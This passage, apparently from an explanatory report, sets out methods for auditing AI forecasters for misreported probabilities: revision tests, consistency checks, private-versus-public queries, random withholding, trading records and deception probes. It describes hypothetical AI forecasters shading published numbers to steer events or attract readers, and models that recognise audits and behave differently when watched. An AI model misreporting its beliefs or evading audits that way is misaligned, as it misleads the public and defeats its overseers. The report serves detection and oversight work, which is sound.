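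If the forecaster is steering for a better Brier score, the gap r − q should equal (r − 0.5) multiplied by the slope of the response. Both towns fit this with a slope of 0.3 (0.105/0.35 and −0.105/−0.35). But ordinary overconfidence also pushes forecasts away from 50% and could produce the same numbers. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs an independent estimate of how strongly drivers react. If drivers ignore the forecast, steering can't be the explanation.

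### Forecasts that change predictably

If a forecaster expects to publish 70% on Friday, it should publish 70% today. An honest forecaster's next revision should therefore be unpredictable, because any change it could foresee would already be in the current number. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) turned this into a test that requires only a dated series of forecasts for the same event, not the outcome. He applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones.

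Smoothing could cause a forecaster's successive revisions to be correlated. Suppose news raises a forecaster's belief from 40% to 70%, but the forecaster publishes 50%, 60% and 70% on successive days to avoid looking erratic. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) found that forecasters absorbed shocks slowly, and that the pattern was consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. But a forecaster that is slow to understand the news would leave the same record. An auditor needs about 90 pairs of successive revisions to detect a correlation of 0.3, and about 800 for a correlation of 0.1.

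An honest forecaster's revisions can also be predictable when its forecasts affect how the public behaves. Suppose the petrol forecaster doesn't realise that drivers react to it, publishes 50%, sees the queues, and updates to 64% and then 68%. The revisions all go up because it honestly keeps underestimating its own effect. A forecaster that had worked out its influence could publish a false 85% from the start and never revise it.

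Auditors must also include a forecast's final move to 0% or 100%, when the outcome is known. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in each of the next ten weeks. An honest forecast that it will happen within that time starts at 40% and falls to 37% after a quiet first week. The forecast keeps falling for as long as nothing happens, but the occasional jump to 100% balances these falls. An auditor who studied only the questions still open would see the predictable falls without the jumps, and would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was misreporting.

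*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found a related problem in language models, whose predictions drifted in predictable ways (a violation of the *martingale* property), and reduced it with further training. They tested the models' internal consistency, not their public forecasts.

### Checking related questions against each other

A forecaster that exaggerates only its headline number may give other probabilities that conflict with it. For example, an 85% chance that every petrol station in town will run dry is inconsistent with a 75% chance that at least half of them will.

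In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten checks of this kind and tried them on forecasters built from eight language models. Some are simple, such as checking whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Others involve conditional forecasts, such as checking whether the chance of P times the chance of Q given P equals the chance of both. To compare violations of different rules, they calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's numbers. A forecaster fails a check if its violation is at least as serious as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

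Consistency checks give results immediately, so they are useful for questions that will take years to resolve. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028. For some conditional checks, inconsistency had a correlation above 0.9 with the forecasters' Brier scores, so it is a good sign of low quality. It is much less clearly a sign of dishonesty, because language models contradict themselves even without a motive to mislead.

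*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured how often models give inconsistent probabilities by asking 15 of them about stock returns. (A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens.) One model gave two non-overlapping ranges of returns probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of 78.33%. A trader could make a certain profit by buying bets on the two separate ranges and selling a bet on the combined range. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most consistent model to 20% for the least. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make a model about ten times more inconsistent.

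An auditor has to compare a suspicious inconsistency with how inconsistent the model usually is. If its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 115% on obscure questions as well as headline ones, misreporting isn't needed to explain the excess. An excess that appeared only on headline questions, and always in the direction that attracted readers, would be stronger evidence of misreporting.

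Passing the consistency checks proves even less. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. A petrol forecaster that publishes 85% for a shortage and 15% for no shortage is also consistent, whatever it actually believes, because the two probabilities add up to 100%.

Operators can also remove inconsistencies after the forecasts are made. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to reconcile the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1. The second model reduced three kinds of inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A simple mathematical adjustment eliminated those inconsistencies but improved accuracy less. Both are sensible ways to improve a product, but a company that shaded a headline number could use them to make related numbers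 consistent with it. An auditor therefore learns more by querying the underlying model than by checking the adjusted forecasts.

### Asking the same question in private

An auditor with access to the model can ask it the same question twice, once for publication and once for private use. The two answers may differ even if the forecaster is honest. In the petrol town, the chance of a shortage is 55% if nobody reads a forecast and 70% if the town reads an honest one, so an honest forecaster would answer 55% for private use and 70% for publication.

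The auditor can avoid this problem by asking the forecaster privately, "If the news service publishes 85%, what will the chance of a shortage be?" A forecaster that understands drivers' reactions and answers truthfully will say 74.5%. If it still publishes 85%, the published figure contradicts its private answer. If its private answer is also 85%, it may have made an honest error.

The same approach can reveal a choice among fixed points, which calibration can't. The auditor asks the newspaper's AI to estimate the chance of a bank run after each possible published forecast, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points. If its estimate matches the published forecast at both 10% and 90%, and it published 90%, its operator should explain why it chose the higher one.

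This test is quick because the auditor doesn't have to wait for outcomes. If a model's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of five points, four or five runs of each version are enough to detect a ten-point difference, while a two-point difference takes about 100 runs of each. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because models are sensitive to irrelevant details, so the auditor should also include pairs of questions that differ just as much in wording but not in whether anyone will publish the answer.

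Models often detect when they are being tested, which makes staged comparisons less reliable. A forecaster could give an auditor consistent answers and still distort its forecasts in real use. Ordinary customers' questions would be harder to identify as part of an audit, so an operator could help by letting an auditor compare anonymised private answers to customers with public forecasts of the same events.

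### Withholding some forecasts at random

After the forecaster has settled on a probability, a news service could decide at random whether to publish it. Comparing outcomes after published and withheld forecasts would measure how much publication changes the event. If a petrol forecaster were honest, shortages would follow 70% of published forecasts and 55% of withheld ones, and the service would need about 160 towns in each group to detect the difference.

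Comparing outcomes after published and withheld warnings measures the warnings' influence, not the forecaster's honesty. Combined with the forecasts, though, the comparison can clear a forecaster that seems to be misreporting. Suppose a health service's AI puts the chance of a disease outbreak at 40%, and outbreaks follow 16% of its published warnings but 40% of its withheld ones. The AI would seem to exaggerate badly if judged by the published warnings alone, but its forecast accurately stated the risk without a warning, as a counterfactual oracle's would. About 50 towns with published warnings and 50 with withheld ones would be enough to show that the warnings made a difference.

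The petrol forecaster that publishes 85% would fail both comparisons, because shortages follow 74.5% of its published forecasts and 55% of its withheld ones.

Withholding a forecast leaves people unwarned when the danger is real, and residents may hear it from neighbouring towns anyway. A service could instead delay forecasts by a few days or display some of them less prominently. That would be safer, but the effect would be smaller, so the test would need more towns to detect it.

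### Trades and rival forecasts

If the forecaster's operator also trades, outsiders can infer limits on its beliefs from its trades. A trader who buys a contract for 50 cents that pays $1 if the event happens presumably thinks the chance is above 50%, and one who sells at 70 cents presumably thinks it is below 70%. If a company believes an event has a 60% chance, publishes 75% and sells its contracts when the price reaches 70 cents, the sale contradicts its forecast, because a company that believed 75% would have kept them.

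A single sale isn't proof of misreporting, since the company might have needed the cash or wanted to reduce its risk. Repeated errors that favor the company's position would be stronger evidence. The auditor could collect every forecast of 75% that the company published while it owned "yes" contracts and check how often the events happened. If they happened only 60% of the time, about 85 such forecasts would be enough to detect the gap. The auditor could then check whether the error reversed when the company held "no" contracts. Outsiders rarely have the records for this, so an exchange or a regulator would have to run the test or require the company to disclose its trades.

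Rival forecasts are easier to get, and they help show whether a forecaster disagrees with its rivals because it has private information. If it knows more than they do, it should be more accurate when they disagree. When the petrol forecaster says 85% and its rivals say 70%, shortages follow 74.5% of the time, so the rivals are closer. An auditor should use forecasts that the rivals made before seeing the suspect one, since they might otherwise copy it. Agreement among rivals is weak evidence of honesty, since they may share a distortion.

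### Looking inside the model

Many AI forecasters write out their reasoning before giving a number. An auditor can check whether the reasoning supports the number and whether it mentions readers, clicks or scores, although a model can leave out its real reasons. Yuan and colleagues' work suggests that the written reasoning contains useful information. When their second model received only the first model's numbers and not its reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

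Researchers have also looked in a model's internal states for signs that its answers are deceptive. They usually use a *probe*, a small classifier whose input is the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. They train the probe on answers they know to be truthful or deceptive, then apply it to new ones. In staged tests, probes can often distinguish deceptive answers from truthful ones.

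Misreported probabilities are harder to detect than false statements of fact. If a model names the wrong capital of France, its internal representations can encode the answer as false, but 74.5% and 85% differ only in degree, and nobody can label the model's true belief. A researcher could train a probe to estimate the model's probabilities on dice games or past events, where there is no reason to shade them, and then use it on live forecasts. The probe would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points to be useful.

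The probe might also pick up the wrong belief. A model forecasting a petrol shortage may represent both a 55% chance of a shortage if no forecast is published and a 70% chance if an honest one is. If the probe found the 55%, an auditor could wrongly accuse the model of misreporting when it honestly published 70%. Andrews and Sarkar raise the more basic question of whether a model's stated probabilities correspond to "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense. If they don't, an auditor can still show that a model gives different numbers to different audiences, but not which of them it believes.

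### A practical audit

Researchers have tried only some of these methods on AI forecasters, and mainly to measure quality:

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Forecasts and outcomes | A convenient fixed point | AI forecasters |
| Errors against audience habits | A separate measure of the habits | Bias that the model shares with readers | Bookmakers; a similar test on human forecasters |
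| Estimated preferences | A long record | Overconfidence that looks like steering | Economic institutions |
| Predictable revisions | Dated updates | A false number that never changes | Economic forecasters; a related test on language models |
| Related questions | Answers to many questions | Consistent falsehoods | AI forecasters |
| Rival forecasts | Independent rivals | Errors that the rivals share | AI forecasters |
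| Internal probes | Access to the model's workings | Small differences in probability | Language models' lies, not forecasts |
| Private against public answers | Access to the model | A model that recognises the test | Proposed |
| Random withholding | The publisher's help | Dishonesty without influence | Proposed |
| Trading records | The operator's accounts | Interests outside the market | Proposed |

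Most of these tests depend on records that only the operator can keep. For each forecast, the operator should log the time, the model version, the exact question, the model's original number, the published number, and, if anyone changed the number, who did and why. The log should also cover forecasts the operator chose not to publish, because it could mislead people by publishing only some of its honest forecasts. To make later edits detectable, the operator could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would no longer match if anyone altered an entry.

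The operator should also disclose whether "40%" means the chance of the event after the forecast is published or the chance if nobody reads it. It should say whether it trained or selected the model on the outcomes of published forecasts, since that can reward steering events, and whether it earns money from clicks, trades or the event itself. It could give sensitive details, such as its current holdings, to an independent auditor and publish them later.

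The auditor should start by comparing the original probabilities in the log with the published ones, because this takes little time and doesn't require knowing the outcomes. If the model said 70% and the company published 85%, the auditor should ask the company to explain the change. There may be a good explanation, such as a statistical correction that the company applies to every forecast, and the auditor can check whether the company applied it to the others.

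If the 85% came from the model itself, the auditor should next ask it privately how likely the event would be once that number was published, and check related questions at the same time. If the private answer is 74.5%, that suggests the model shaded its published forecast, and the auditor should look at its reasoning and how the company trained it. If the private answer is also 85%, the cause is probably an honest error or private information, and only outcomes can settle which. While waiting for those outcomes, the auditor can check any trades.

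Once enough events have resolved, the auditor can check calibration separately for questions readers can and can't influence, and for subjects the audience does and doesn't find exciting. The auditor should choose these groups before seeing the results, because 20 independent tests of an honest forecaster at the 5% significance level will produce one false alarm on average. If miscalibration appears mainly where readers have influence, random withholding is worth doing despite its drawbacks. Probes should come last, since they need the most access and are the least proven for this purpose.

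For a rare event, such as the failure of a particular large bank, there will never be enough outcomes to check the forecasts against. The auditor then has only the log, the private questions and the trading records, and should examine them before the forecast is published.
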